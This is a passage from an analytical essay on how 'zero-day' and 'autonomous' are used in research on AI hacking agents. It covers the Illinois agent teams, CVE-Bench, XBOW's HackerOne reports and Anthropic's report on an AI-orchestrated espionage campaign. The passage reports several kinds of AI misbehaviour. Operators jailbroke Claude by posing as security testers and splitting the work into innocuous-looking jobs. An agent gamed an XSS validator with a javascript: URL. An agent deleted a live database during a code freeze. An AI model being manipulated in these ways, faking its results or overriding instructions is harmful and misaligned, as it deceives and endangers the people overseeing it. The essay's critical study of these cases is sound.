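The paper's wording about deployers is its closest to ordinary usage. Zhu and colleagues justify it by citing Bilge and Dumitras's point that deployers cannot protect themselves against a flaw they have not heard of. But anyone running one of these programs could have read the entry. Taken literally, the wording would also make Bramley's search-box flaw a zero-day again in October 2024, six months after the patch came out, at a library whose staff had missed the announcement. The same section defines a one-day vulnerability as disclosed but unpatched, and all 14 flaws fit that description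 in the sandbox.

### How the team worked and what help it had

The team was a response to a weakness in the April agent. When an agent works alone, web pages and error messages use up the limited amount of text that its model can consider at once. After starting on one class of flaw, it also has trouble going back to try another.

Zhu and colleagues split the work among a planner, a manager and six specialists. The planner decides which pages and kinds of attack look promising. The manager reads each specialist's results and can send the same specialist back with more detailed instructions or pass the findings to a different one. Four of the specialists each handle one class of flaw, one uses the scanning tool ZAP, and one handles web hacking in general. Each starts with a fresh record, so one specialist's dead ends don't clutter the record of the next.

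The logs for flusity-CMS show how information moved between the specialists. The specialist in SQL injection failed three times, but its attempts pointed to the administrator's page. The system then used the specialist in cross-site request forgery, a class of flaw in which an attacker's web page makes a logged-in user's browser send a command the user never intended. This specialist's task was narrower and covered only the menus and actions on the administrator's page. It created a new menu, noted the steps, and built a web page that would exploit the flaw in the CVE entry by repeating those steps if an administrator opened it.

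This structure mattered more than anything else the researchers tested. When they ran the specialists at random, without planning, pass at 1 fell by a factor of 13, to roughly one success in 70 attempts. Replacing the specialists with a single general agent halved pass at 5.

The help that the agents received is harder to assess. Zhu and colleagues say they gathered documents "for the specific vulnerability at hand", which could mean documents about the exact flaws in the test. The phrase more likely refers to the class of flaw, since each specialist had its own set of documents and the reference list includes general guides to SQL injection and cross-site scripting. A human attacker could easily find the same guides, so providing them is fair.

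The user accounts help the agent more. An account gives it access that a stranger on the internet would not have, and a hint that the flaw lies behind the login page. For flusity-CMS, the supplied account opened the administrator's page. A researcher looking for flaws in a private copy of the program would have such an account anyway, so the test is more like that kind of research than an attack on somebody else's website.

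The login also complicates one run on flusity-CMS. Zhu and colleagues report that the agent planted a script in a post, exploiting a flaw other than the catalogued one. If nobody had reported that flaw before, it was the closest thing in the test to a zero-day in the vendor-based sense, but the scoring had no way to count it. It may also not have been a flaw, because some website programs deliberately let administrators put scripts in posts.

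### Two sets of figures

The success rates in the teams paper were higher in the first preprint, whose first author was Richard Fang, than in the version that Zhu and colleagues published at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026.

| | First preprint, June 2024 | Published version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws | 15 in the text, 14 in the tables | 14 |
| Pass at 5 | 53% | 42% |
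| Pass at 1 | 33.3% | 18% |
| Team compared with a single agent, neither given a description, pass at 5 | 2.7 times as high | 2.0 times as high |
| The same comparison, pass at 1 | 4.5 times as high | 4.3 times as high |
| Single agent given the description, compared with the team, pass at 5 | 1.4 times as high | 1.8 times as high |

The preprint's 53% success rate matches eight successes out of 15, but its tables list only 14 flaws. No whole number of successes out of 14 gives 53%, so the researchers seem to have counted a flaw that the tables leave out. The published version drops two of the listed flaws, in WPZest and Reportico, and adds flaws in Dolibarr and Zabbix. It also gives the SQL specialist the attack program sqlmap, which the preprint had excluded for technical reasons. Because the flaws and tools differ, the two sets of results do not show whether the system itself got better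 or worse.

The abstract of the published version says that the team improves on earlier agents "by up to 4.3×", a figure that is for pass at 1. On pass at 5, the researchers' main measure, the team did twice as well as the single agent.

Both multiples rest on very few successes. The percentages fit 13 successful attempts out of 70 for the team and three for the single agent. One more success for the single agent would have lowered the 4.3 multiple to about 3.3. The finding that the team did better is probably sound, because the difference is large on both measures, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

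The open-source models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 exploited none of the flaws, partly because they often refused the task or kept repeating the same wrong approach. OpenAI's o3, a later reasoning model, did no better than GPT-4 in this system.

### The case for calling them zero-days

The usage has a serious defence, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Somebody who discovers an unknown flaw has no description of it.
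2. The agents had no description either, whether from the prompt, the training data or a search.
3. An agent that succeeded under these conditions could therefore have exploited the flaw before anyone reported it.
4. The researchers stated what they meant by "zero-day", and the term has no single agreed meaning.

The claim that the agents had no description of the flaws depends partly on the flaws being newer than the model's training data, and stated cutoffs are less precise than they look. The one-day paper gives 6 November 2023 for GPT-4, and the preprint of the teams paper gives December 2023 for the version tested there. The imprecision makes no difference for the 14 flaws, since the oldest entry dates from 1 February 2024.

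The date of a CVE entry can also be misleading. An identifier may stay reserved for months before the entry appears, and in open-source software anyone can read a fix as soon as it is added to the public code. Two of the 11 flaws that Fang and colleagues treated as post-cutoff have identifiers from 2023, although their entries came out in February and March 2024. People may have discussed these flaws publicly before GPT-4's training data ended. All 14 flaws in the teams paper have 2024 identifiers, so public discussion before the cutoff is less likely. The researchers kept their code and prompts private at OpenAI's request, so outsiders still cannot check what the agents saw.

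The weakest step is the inference that the agents could have exploited the flaws before anyone reported them. This holds for each individual flaw if the agent really had no hints. But it is much weaker evidence of how the agents would do in a search for unknown flaws, because the researchers already knew three things that someone doing such a search would not.

Zhu and colleagues knew that every target contained a flaw. Each attempt cost $4.39 on average and 18% succeeded, so an exploit cost about $24, which they compare with $75 for a human expert. If only one program in ten contained a flaw of this kind, the same agent would spend about $244 per exploit, most of it on programs without one. The expert's costs would rise too, so the agent might still be cheaper, but the $24 figure applies only when every target is known to contain a flaw. Even if nearly every program has some undiscovered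 flaw, far fewer have one that an agent can reach through a web browser in a few minutes.

Zhu and colleagues also knew that each flaw could be reproduced, because they had tried to exploit every candidate by hand and left out any they could not. They preferred flaws with a clear trigger. Flaws that appear only under unusual conditions are hard for researchers to reproduce and presumably hard for agents to find, so the selection probably made the test easier. They acknowledge that choosing open-source web software may have biased their sample.

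The researchers could also check the agent's results, because they knew which page and which input to look for in the logs. Someone searching for unknown vulnerabilities has to decide whether odd behaviour is a vulnerability, as someone had to do with the 100 reports from Sean Heelan's runs on Linux. How much this matters depends on the attack. Logging in as the administrator shows an agent that its attack worked, but an agent that plants a script for other people's browsers may get no sign of whether it succeeded.

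The result still has value, because exploiting a flaw without a description is harder and more interesting than exploiting one with it. Researchers also needed a name for this task. A title such as "Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Vulnerabilities Without a Description" would have been accurate but less striking.

### The argument on Schneier's blog

On 17 June 2024, within two weeks of the preprint's release, Schneier told readers that the models "aren't finding new vulnerabilities" but were exploiting zero-days, "which means they are not trained on them". This baffled readers who used the vendor-based sense, in which a zero-day is new by definition.

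A commenter called SHL answered that a zero-day is a flaw that someone has discovered but that the vendor and the public don't know about. None of the 14 met that definition. Another commenter, Winter, replied that the abstract gives the researchers' definition, that SHL's personal definition was irrelevant, and that discussing a paper in terms other than its own would be "hugely confusing". SHL replied that they did not care how the researchers interpreted the word, and that a respected security blog should use the original meaning.

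Winter is right that a stated definition settles what a paper means, but wrong that the researchers "rigorously define their terminology". The abstract defines the term by what the agent knows, the background section defines it by what the deployer knows, and the 14 flaws satisfy only the abstract's definition. The title includes no definition, and far more people will have read it than the abstract. SHL's complaint is therefore reasonable as advice on writing for security professionals, but wrong as a claim about what the word must mean.

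Clive Robinson, a regular commenter there, asked "How unknown?" A model that has seen enough examples of a class of flaw may recognise the pattern and find another example that it has never read about. The Illinois agents had this kind of knowledge from both GPT-4's training and the documents that the researchers supplied.

### How later tests use the label

The Illinois group's next project, *CVE-Bench* (2025), has a "zero-day setting" and a "one-day setting" for each of its 40 critical flaws in web applications. The settings differ only in whether the prompt includes the catalogue's description of the flaw. This definition of "zero-day" does not depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, which the teams paper had treated as necessary for a valid test.

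The scoring changed too. The teams paper required the agent to use the listed flaw, but *CVE-Bench* accepts any flaw that lets the agent achieve one of eight goals, such as logging in as the administrator, reading a secret table in the database or making the site stop responding. A program checks the result. In one task, the CVE entry describes an SQL injection flaw on an inner page of a payroll system. The agent AutoGPT found a different one in the login form and got in as the administrator with an input much like Ana's in the Bramley example, which counted as a success.

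This produced an odd result. AutoGPT did better in the zero-day setting than in the one-day setting, because without a description it was free to look for easier flaws. The description had pointed it towards a harder one. (The introduction to *CVE-Bench* attributes the best score of 13% to the one-day setting, but the results and the conclusion give it for the zero-day setting.)

OpenAI has adopted the benchmark and its "zero-day" label. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI reports running *CVE-Bench* in the "zero-day prompt configuration". It ran 34 of the 40 tasks, gave the model no access to the source code, and measured pass at 1 over three attempts. OpenAI explains that "zero-day" here means that the model gets a general task description without details of the flaw, so a careful reader will not be misled.

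But the flaws had been in the public catalogue since May and June 2024. By July 2026, a new model's training data could easily include the entries, the published exploits and even the benchmark's own code, which the Illinois group had put online. The tasks would then no longer be zero-days in the group's original cutoff sense, and only the prompt would still fit the name.

The same system card also uses "zero-day" in a sense much closer to the practitioners'. OpenAI reports results from FrontierCyber, a benchmark by the security company Irregular that tests models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, solved 19 of 197 challenges. One of the zero-days it found was a flaw in a widely used database system that let users with read-only access change and delete data. The card therefore uses the same term, within a few pages, for flaws that had been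 public for two years and flaws that the testers had only just uncovered.

*ZeroDayBench* (2026) deals with the memory problem by transplanting flaws into other open-source code, creating 22 new critical vulnerabilities for a model to find and patch. A model cannot have read about a flaw in a place where it never existed before, so the test does not depend on a developer's stated cutoff. These are not zero-days in the vendor-based sense either, because the real program does not contain the flaw and its vendor has nothing to fix. As in the Illinois tests, the flaws are still known to exist, and people with the answers can check the results.

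### Current scores

Scores on these tests now range from near zero to near the maximum, which is another reason not to treat "zero-day" as a single ability.

The best score on *CVE-Bench* in the zero-day setting was 13% in the original paper and has since risen to 90%, which *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 models do slightly better than earlier generations, and that its own security experts consider the vulnerabilities relatively straightforward.

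Weaker models still struggle on the same tasks. *CyberEvolver* describes a system that rewrites its own agent after each failure, changing how it plans and uses tools. With the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and up to 16 attempts per flaw, its success rate was 37.5%. Averaged over several benchmarks, rerunning the original agent unchanged for 16 attempts instead of four raised the success rate by only 1.4%. Failures on the same flaw are therefore far from independent, and a formula that assumes independent attempts would overestimate the success rate.

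In *ZeroDayBench*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet solve the tasks autonomously. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the result no longer measures what current AI can do.

The most recent figures are from FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "elite". GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, solved 14%, 15% and 17% of the same easy, medium and hard challenges.

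| Test | What "zero-day" refers to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teams paper, zero-day setting | Catalogued flaws newer than the model's training data, with no description | 42% pass at 5 (GPT-4) |
| *CVE-Bench*, zero-day setting | Catalogued flaws from 2024, with no description | 90% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| *ZeroDayBench* | Flaws transplanted into other code | Not solved autonomously by the three models tested |
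| FrontierCyber | Flaws in real, current products that nobody planted | 63% easy, 30% medium, 39% hard, 0% elite (GPT-6 Astra) |

Some FrontierCyber challenges require finding a new vulnerability, while others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic set-up. The percentages are therefore not a count of zero-days, even though Irregular presents them under the heading "Zero-Day Discovery on Real Systems". A reader would need the number of successes of each kind to learn how many unknown flaws GPT-6 Astra found.

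A test built on disclosed flaws can also turn up undisclosed ones. In 2026, SecurityWeek reported that GPT-6 Astra found two zero-day vulnerabilities on its own during an evaluation that used recently disclosed flaws. The Illinois agent may have done something similar in its second run on flusity-CMS, but in 2024 the researchers recorded that result as the wrong flaw.

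## What makes a hacking system autonomous

Disputes about the word "autonomous" are about who did the work in a hacking operation. That work includes choosing the target, planning the attack, carrying it out, approving the risky steps, checking that the findings are real, and reporting them. An AI system may do some of these jobs alone while people do the rest.

Suppose a group of libraries hires a security firm to test Bramley, the invented loans program. The libraries choose the target and supply a reader's login. The firm's agent works overnight, tries several approaches and breaks in through the search box. In the morning a consultant repeats the attack, discards two false alarms and sends the libraries a report. The firm can truthfully advertise that nobody guided the break-in, and a competitor can truthfully reply that people decided what to attack and which findings to believe. They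 disagree about whether the system is autonomous, even though they agree on the facts.

### Automated, autonomous and unsupervised

A task is automated if a machine carries it out without a person performing each step. An autonomous system must also perceive its surroundings and adapt its actions to reach a goal, including in situations its designers never programmed it to handle. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) takes this distinction from robotics, where a factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times is automated but not autonomous.

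An older web scanner checks a site against a list of known signatures and flags any matches. An AI agent can decide which parts of the site look promising and adapt its attack to what it finds. The Illinois team included both an automated tool, sqlmap, and an agent that chose its own steps, including when and where to run sqlmap.

Supervision is separate from whether a system chooses its own steps. A scanner that runs on a timer every night is unsupervised but doesn't choose its steps, while an agent that chooses its steps may still have to wait for a person's permission before every command.

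In nearly all the tests in this field, a person assigned the target and the agent then worked on it alone. The agent was unsupervised but still following instructions, whereas some readers will take "autonomous hacking" to mean that the AI system decided to attack somebody.

An agent can also do something uninstructed in the middle of an assigned task. In the conference slides *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt (2025), a researcher at the security company XBOW, describes an agent that had to prove it had found cross-site scripting by supplying a web address that made a script run on the target site. The agent instead supplied an address beginning with `javascript:`, which makes the browser run the script whether or not the site has a flaw. Nobody had told it to cheat, and that would be true even if a person had approved every step of the run.

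### Six levels adapted from driving

Mayoral-Vilches proposed six levels of autonomy for security tools. He adapted them from the levels of driving automation in SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no tools | A person does everything without any computing tools | None in practice |
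| 1, manual tools | A person makes every decision, and tools carry out commands | Metasploit |
| 2, LLM-assisted | A language model suggests what to do, and a person does it | PentestGPT |
| 3, semi-automated | The system scans, exploits and reports in well-defined scenarios, and people handle unusual cases, validation and fixes | AutoPT, VulnBot |
| 4, "cybersecurity AIs" | The system covers the whole job, from planning to suggesting fixes, under human oversight | CAI |
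| 5, autonomous | The system handles every task in all conditions without people | None |

His strictest claim, about Level 5, is that a system is not fully autonomous if a person can veto anything it does, even in a later review, because that person is then part of the decision. An autonomous machine acts, observes the result and acts again, and a required human click breaks that loop.

The claim is right about the operation as a whole, because a reviewer who can block reports partly determines which ones come out. But it gives odd results when applied to the agent alone. If two identical agents produce the same attacks, but one has a reviewer who approves everything and the other has no reviewer, only the second could qualify for Level 5. The level therefore records who has authority over the agent and reveals little about what the agent can do. This helps a company decide whom to hold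 responsible for an agent's mistakes, but it is less useful for estimating what criminals could do with the same agent, because they can delete the approval step.

The scale also combines how independently a system works with the range of tasks it handles. In Mayoral-Vilches's table, a system must handle fixes as well as attacks to rise above Level 3, so an agent that broke into companies without human approval but never fixed anything would be "semi-automated". He is not entirely consistent about approval. He writes that a system that requires human clicks can't rise above Level 3, but he places both XBOW's system and his own, CAI, at Levels 3 to 4, though people oversee both.

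SAE's engineers avoid "autonomous", the word he chose for the top level. In SAE Update (2022), the organisation's magazine, one of them calls it a deprecated term that had been inappropriate "right from day one in J3016". Robotics researchers had long used it for systems that make their own decisions, but in casual use it came to mean much the same as "automated", and security companies now use it just as loosely.

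### Approving each action or reviewing it later

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposed a scale with five levels. At L0, a person does the work, and at L1, the machine only advises. At L2, the machine prepares an action and waits for a person to approve it. At L3, a person sets limits in advance and the machine acts freely within them. The person can stop it at any moment and checks a sample of its actions afterwards. At L4, the machine acts and people find out later or not at all. Both L2 and L3 are often called "human oversight", and Ghanem thinks most disputes about oversight are about which one people mean.

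Ghanem assigns levels to individual actions, whereas Mayoral-Vilches assigns them to whole systems. Ghanem decides how much freedom a machine should have for an action by considering how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, how quickly someone must decide, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the inputs. Fuzzing, feeding a program masses of malformed input to see if it crashes, may run at L4 on an isolated machine. Running exploits against an isolated copy of a system may go up to L3. Attacks on a live system stay at L2 and require explicit permission for each target.

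Ghanem gives the most weight to whether an action can be undone. In a 2025 case, an agent deleted a live database despite an instruction declaring a code freeze, but a stored snapshot preserved the data.

On this scale full autonomy already exists for some work. Ghanem cites two contests run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that prohibited human involvement. In the 2025 final, AI systems found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software, plus 18 real ones that nobody had known about, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also patched 11 of the 18. Mayoral-Vilches had written two months earlier that no Level 5 system existed. The results are consistent with his claim, since the organisers chose the software and Level 5 requires a system to work in all conditions. They do show that such systems can find real flaws without a person approving each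 step.

Autonomy should not be treated as a measure of skill. The machine that won the earlier contest, in 2016, found, exploited and patched flaws without human involvement. It then competed by invitation in a hacking tournament for people and finished last.

### Grading 47 offensive systems

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) grades 47 offensive systems from the research literature for autonomy on a scale from 0 to 3. It places 39 (83%) at Level 3, the highest. Five are at Level 2, where the system needs approval at critical points, and three are at Level 1, where it assists a human operator. Of 35 defensive systems, only five reach Level 3.

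The 39 include the Illinois team of agents and VulnBot, which Mayoral-Vilches calls semi-automated. Most of that disagreement comes from the wording of the survey's top level, which covers systems that work with "minimal or no human intervention". Mayoral-Vilches separates his Levels 3 and 4 from his Level 5 by whether a person sometimes steps in, a distinction the survey's scale doesn't make. Shahriar and colleagues also give PentestGPT as an example of the trend towards fully autonomous attacks, but Mayoral-Vilches, who helped build it, puts it at the level where a person carries out every action.

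The same arrangement gets quite different labels on the three scales:

| Arrangement | Mayoral-Vilches (0 to 5) | Ghanem (L0 to L4) | Shahriar and colleagues (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model suggests attacks and a person carries them out | 2 | L1 | 0 or 1 |
| An agent waits for approval before each action | 3 at most | L2 | 1 or 2 |
| An agent acts within set limits, and a person can stop it | 3 or 4 | L3 | 3 |
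| An agent acts and nobody can intervene | 5, if it handles every task in all conditions | L4 | 3 |

Depending on the scale, "Level 3" can therefore mean a system that needs a person ready to take over, one that acts within limits, or one with as much freedom as the scale allows.

Shahriar and colleagues graded each system by the authority its designers gave it, so the 83% doesn't measure success. An agent that failed against every target would still be at Level 3 if nobody had to approve its steps. They attribute the gap between attack and defence partly to risk. Offensive agents often work in sandboxes, while a defensive agent that disconnects the wrong machine can disrupt the business it protects. Much of the autonomy in the survey exists because the researchers had no reason to require approval.

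### XBOW's claim and what its staff did

In June 2025, XBOW announced that its AI system had reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems, often for a reward called a bug bounty. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes the system as "fully autonomous" and says it "requires no human input", but the post also describes a good deal of human work.

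| Job | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Scoring software built by XBOW's staff, who also sorted some of the rules by hand |
| Planning and attacking | The AI agent |
| Approving individual attack steps | Nobody, according to XBOW's founder |
| Checking findings | Automated checks, then XBOW's security team |
| Reporting | XBOW, after its security team had reviewed each report |

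HackerOne had hundreds of thousands of possible targets, too many for a start-up to test. XBOW's staff built software that scored websites on signals such as login forms, firewalls and the number of pages an attacker could reach. The software also grouped near-identical sites by comparing their text and screenshots, so the agent did not waste effort on copies. Language models and staff worked together through each company's rules on what outsiders may test. They made mistakes, and one company that did not allow automatic scanners removed XBOW.

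In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, called the system completely autonomous but said that "you need to decide what you point it at" and that a person might also supply login details. After that, it ran without help. If a task took more than 100 attempts, engineers treated this as a sign that the model needed adjusting.

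Under Ghanem's rules, an agent attacking live websites should wait for approval of each action. XBOW's agent did not, yet humans were still too involved in the system for Mayoral-Vilches to call it autonomous.

Finding possible flaws is easier than checking which are real. Dolan-Gavitt explained why with the example of a medical test for a rare disease, and the same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose one page in 10,000 has a certain flaw, and a test is right 99% of the time. Among a million pages, the test will flag 99 of the 100 with the flaw and 9,999 of the 999,900 without it, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

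XBOW dealt with this by requiring the agent to supply evidence that a separate program, the validator, could check. For cross-site scripting, the validator opened the page in a browser to see whether the script ran. For SQL injection, the agent had to supply one request that made the database pause for one second and another that made it pause for five, and the validator sent both and timed the replies. When XBOW's researchers controlled the target, they could use a stronger check by hiding a secret string where no outsider should be able to read it. They could not do that on other companies' websites, and Dolan-Gavitt acknowledges that some checks used there had somewhat higher rates of false positives (reports of flaws that do not exist).

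### What happened to the 1,060 reports

XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports and published their status in June 2025:

| Status | Reports | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The company had fixed the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | The company had accepted the report but not fixed the flaw |
| New | 33 | Nobody had processed the report yet |
| Pending | 125 | The company was still reviewing it |
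| Duplicate | 208 | An earlier report covered the same flaw |
| Informative | 209 | The company closed the report without treating it as a flaw to fix |
| Not applicable | 36 | The report was invalid or outside the rules |

These add up to 1,044, slightly short of the stated total. Companies had accepted 433 (49%) of the 886 reports that remain after excluding the 158 new and pending ones. Another 23% were duplicates, which usually means the flaw was real but somebody else had reported it first. The remaining 28% were "informative" or "not applicable". XBOW's statement that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" is therefore wrong by its own figures.

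XBOW said that many of the informative reports concerned issues that particular companies had excluded, such as flaws in other firms' software. Acceptance varied widely between companies. In a Hacker News discussion mirrored by frontpage, one commenter counted 22 valid reports out of 24 closed ones for Walt Disney, but three out of 43 for AT&T. If XBOW's explanation is right, its agent found real weaknesses that XBOW should not have reported. The mistake would then have been in reading the companies' rules, a job that XBOW's staff and software shared.

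### What the leaderboard measured

HackerOne's main leaderboard ranks accounts by reputation points. According to HackerOne's documentation for bounty programmes, an account gains seven points for an accepted report, gains none for an informative one, and loses five for one the company marks as not applicable. It loses nothing if the sender withdraws the report as not applicable. HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation* also describes a bonus of 10 to 50 points for each bounty, depending on the bounty's size.

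XBOW's staff had withdrawn most of the 36 not-applicable reports. Each withdrawal avoided a five-point penalty, so together they saved XBOW at most 180 points. The 433 accepted reports were worth about 3,000 points before bonuses, if each earned the standard seven. The withdrawals can therefore hardly explain XBOW's position. Around 2,100 of the 3,000 points were provisional, because HackerOne takes back the seven points if a triaged report later closes as anything other than resolved.

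Researchers can build reputation on HackerOne by reporting many ordinary flaws or a few serious ones. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW was closer to the former, and that its score of around 17 reflected flaws of low to medium severity. CyberScoop calls this a reputation score, but it is probably the separate Impact score, which HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* defines as the average reputation earned per bounty, on a scale from 0 to 50.

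Over 90 days, companies rated 54 of the flaws XBOW found as critical, 242 as high, 524 as medium and 65 as low. Amélie Koran, who has worked in security for Walmart and the US government, told CyberScoop that XBOW's findings looked like "surface material", which somewhat undersells them, since a third were rated high or critical.

The ranking also compared a company with individual people. HackerOne later separated the two, as its *Hacking in the Age of AI* explains. According to de Moor, the bounties did not yet cover the cost of running the system. By August, XBOW ranked first worldwide for the second quarter, which Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, took as proof that an AI can perform at the highest level of security research. The ranking is good evidence that XBOW sent companies many valid reports, but it is not evidence of autonomy, because HackerOne awards the same points whether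 a person or a machine found the flaw.

### Did human review contribute to the result?

XBOW's security team reviewed every report before submission. Mayoral-Vilches argues that this shows even an "autonomous" bug hunter needed people to confirm its findings. If reviewers threw out false reports, they raised the share of reports that companies accepted and protected XBOW from penalties. A Hacker News commenter similarly said that people had filtered both what went into the system and what came out.

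Mayoral-Vilches also counts the people who designed the prompts, built the tools and guided the decision logic. This part of the argument is too broad. Every machine has designers, so if design counted as human involvement, no machine could be autonomous.

XBOW replies that the findings were "fully automated" and that staff reviewed them only to comply with HackerOne's policy. Prins's *Welcome, Hackbots* announced that policy in February 2025, saying that AI systems "must not operate in a fully autonomous manner—yet" and that human experts must investigate, validate and confirm every potential vulnerability before submission. XBOW would have had to review its reports even if the system never made a mistake, so the review does not show that the system needed it. Prins's *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* gives XBOW some support by crediting the company's automated validators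 as a possible answer to false reports.

But the policy also weakens XBOW's claim, because it required people to investigate findings, not just approve them. If the security team investigated all of the roughly 1,060 findings, that was substantial human work, and if it only glanced at them, XBOW did not follow the rule. Either way, the system could not have operated fully autonomously on a platform that prohibited it. XBOW could still be right that the review changed nothing, because its staff may have investigated every finding and agreed with all of them.

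The number of reports that staff rejected or changed would largely settle this. If the validators passed 1,080 reports and staff rejected 20, the review made almost no difference, and XBOW's description of its findings is fair. If the validators passed 3,000 and staff rejected 1,940, staff did most of the sorting. Both scenarios are consistent with what XBOW published. Another Hacker News commenter asked how many findings staff had to review and what share were real, but XBOW's post gives neither figure. The AI's overall share of the work, like the 80 to 90 percent that Anthropic later reported for an espionage campaign, would not answer the question, because rejecting a report takes far less work than producing it.

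There is some indirect evidence of how much the review mattered. De Moor put the system's false-positive rate at between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. If that rate applies to reports that passed the validators, a batch of this size would contain at most about a hundred false reports, and the review would have been useful but not decisive. Dolan-Gavitt wrote in the Hacker News discussion that an exploit is evidence an AI model "can't fake", but two months later he described in his slides three ways in which models had fooled the validator for cross-site scripting. XBOW presumably closed those gaps once it found them, but someone had to notice them first, possibly by reviewing reports. The only published count of staff overruling the system is of reports withdrawn after submission, which had already passed the review.

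A low rejection rate could mean that the system was accurate or that the reviewers had stopped paying attention, as people tend to do when a machine is usually right. Ghanem suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule a machine with how often it is wrong. XBOW could have added some known false reports to the queue and counted how many its reviewers caught.

Both sides had a commercial interest. XBOW was promoting its product and had just raised $75 million. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops the competing system CAI, and he presents CAI's openness as an advantage over XBOW's redacted examples. He also quotes "one security researcher" who warned that overstating AI capabilities can mislead buyers. The user vmayoral posted the same sentence in the Hacker News discussion, in a comment promoting CAI, so the researcher is apparently Mayoral-Vilches himself. His main evidence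 is still sound because it comes from XBOW's own post.

Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, described XBOW's workflow to CyberScoop as "autonomous within the scope you set for it". That description fits the attack itself well. The phrase "automated discovery with human review" would have accurately described the whole operation, while leaving open how much the review mattered.

Platforms still hold people responsible for what their AI systems submit. GitHub's *Raising the bar* requires researchers to validate a finding before they send it, whatever tool produced it. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026) reports that a surge of AI-driven submissions began in February 2026, and that between July and September the platform expanded its use of AI agents to close reports that were clearly spam or duplicates. One AI system can now find a supposed flaw and another can reject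 it, with the sender's check as the only human step in between.

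## The espionage campaign reported as 80 to 90 percent AI-run

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. Over the next ten days it uncovered a spying operation, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group and named GTG-1002. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

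Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), attributes 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical operations" to AI working independently. Security researchers soon disputed how independent the AI had been, but the figure is hard to confirm or refute without knowing what it measures.

### How the operators and Claude divided the work

The operators built a framework, a program that broke each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to copies of Claude equipped with hacking tools. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing defences and by assigning jobs that each looked harmless on its own.

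| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Very little | Chose the target and persuaded Claude that the work was legitimate |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the target's systems and looked for weaknesses, often for several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Breaking in | Wrote, tested and used exploits | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials, and worked out where each was valid | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
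| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Handover | Documented the whole operation | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

Anthropic names three steps that needed a person's approval: moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, using stolen credentials to reach further systems, and making the final choice of which data to take and keep. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimated "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. A "campaign" here seems to mean the attack on one target, so 30 complete campaigns would have needed 120 to 180 human decisions. The real number was probably lower because most of the attacks failed.

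The report describes this arrangement under the heading "AI-driven autonomous operations with human supervision". The heading is consistent if "autonomous" means that Claude chose and adapted its own steps, but contradictory if it means that nobody had to approve anything, as it does on the strictest autonomy scale.

Anthropic also contrasts the campaign with an extortion case from earlier in 2025, in which humans were "very much still in the loop, directing the operations". Anthropic evidently meant people who direct the work, but many readers would also count a person who must approve every break-in as being in the loop.

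### What is the percentage a share of?

Anthropic uses different terms for the work of which the AI did 80 to 90 percent. The report's summary calls it "tactical operations", and a later page calls it "all tactical work", with people in strategic roles. The next paragraph estimates the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". In the shorter post, the AI performed 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign".

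These figures can't all measure the same quantity unless strategy took almost no effort or Anthropic counted it as tactical. Suppose an attack takes ten hours of tactical work, Claude does eight and a half of those hours, and people spend another two hours choosing the target and planning. Claude has then done 85% of the tactical work but only 71% of the total.

The report gives no formula for the 80 to 90 percent estimate, but cites the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. At the peak of its activity, the group sent Claude thousands of requests, at several per second. The shorter post originally had "thousands of requests per second". Anthropic corrected this the next day, lowering the claimed speed by a factor of roughly a thousand.

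The corrected speed is still far too fast for a person typing each request. Anthropic concludes that this speed "proves the use of an autonomous model", but a web scanner can be just as fast, so it proves only that the work was automated. A record of Claude changing its approach after encountering something unexpected would be better evidence of autonomy.

Anthropic also notes that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, and infers that the model was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to the operators. It is reasonable to infer that Claude read the files, but a model summarising documents for a human reader would also take in far more than it wrote.

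More importantly, Anthropic could see only what happened in Claude. It could count the model's requests, but not the hours that operators spent planning, building the framework or checking results with other tools. It also couldn't count the hours worked by the teams that apparently took over afterwards. The estimate of human effort is therefore more likely too low than too high.

### Measuring by time, actions and decisions

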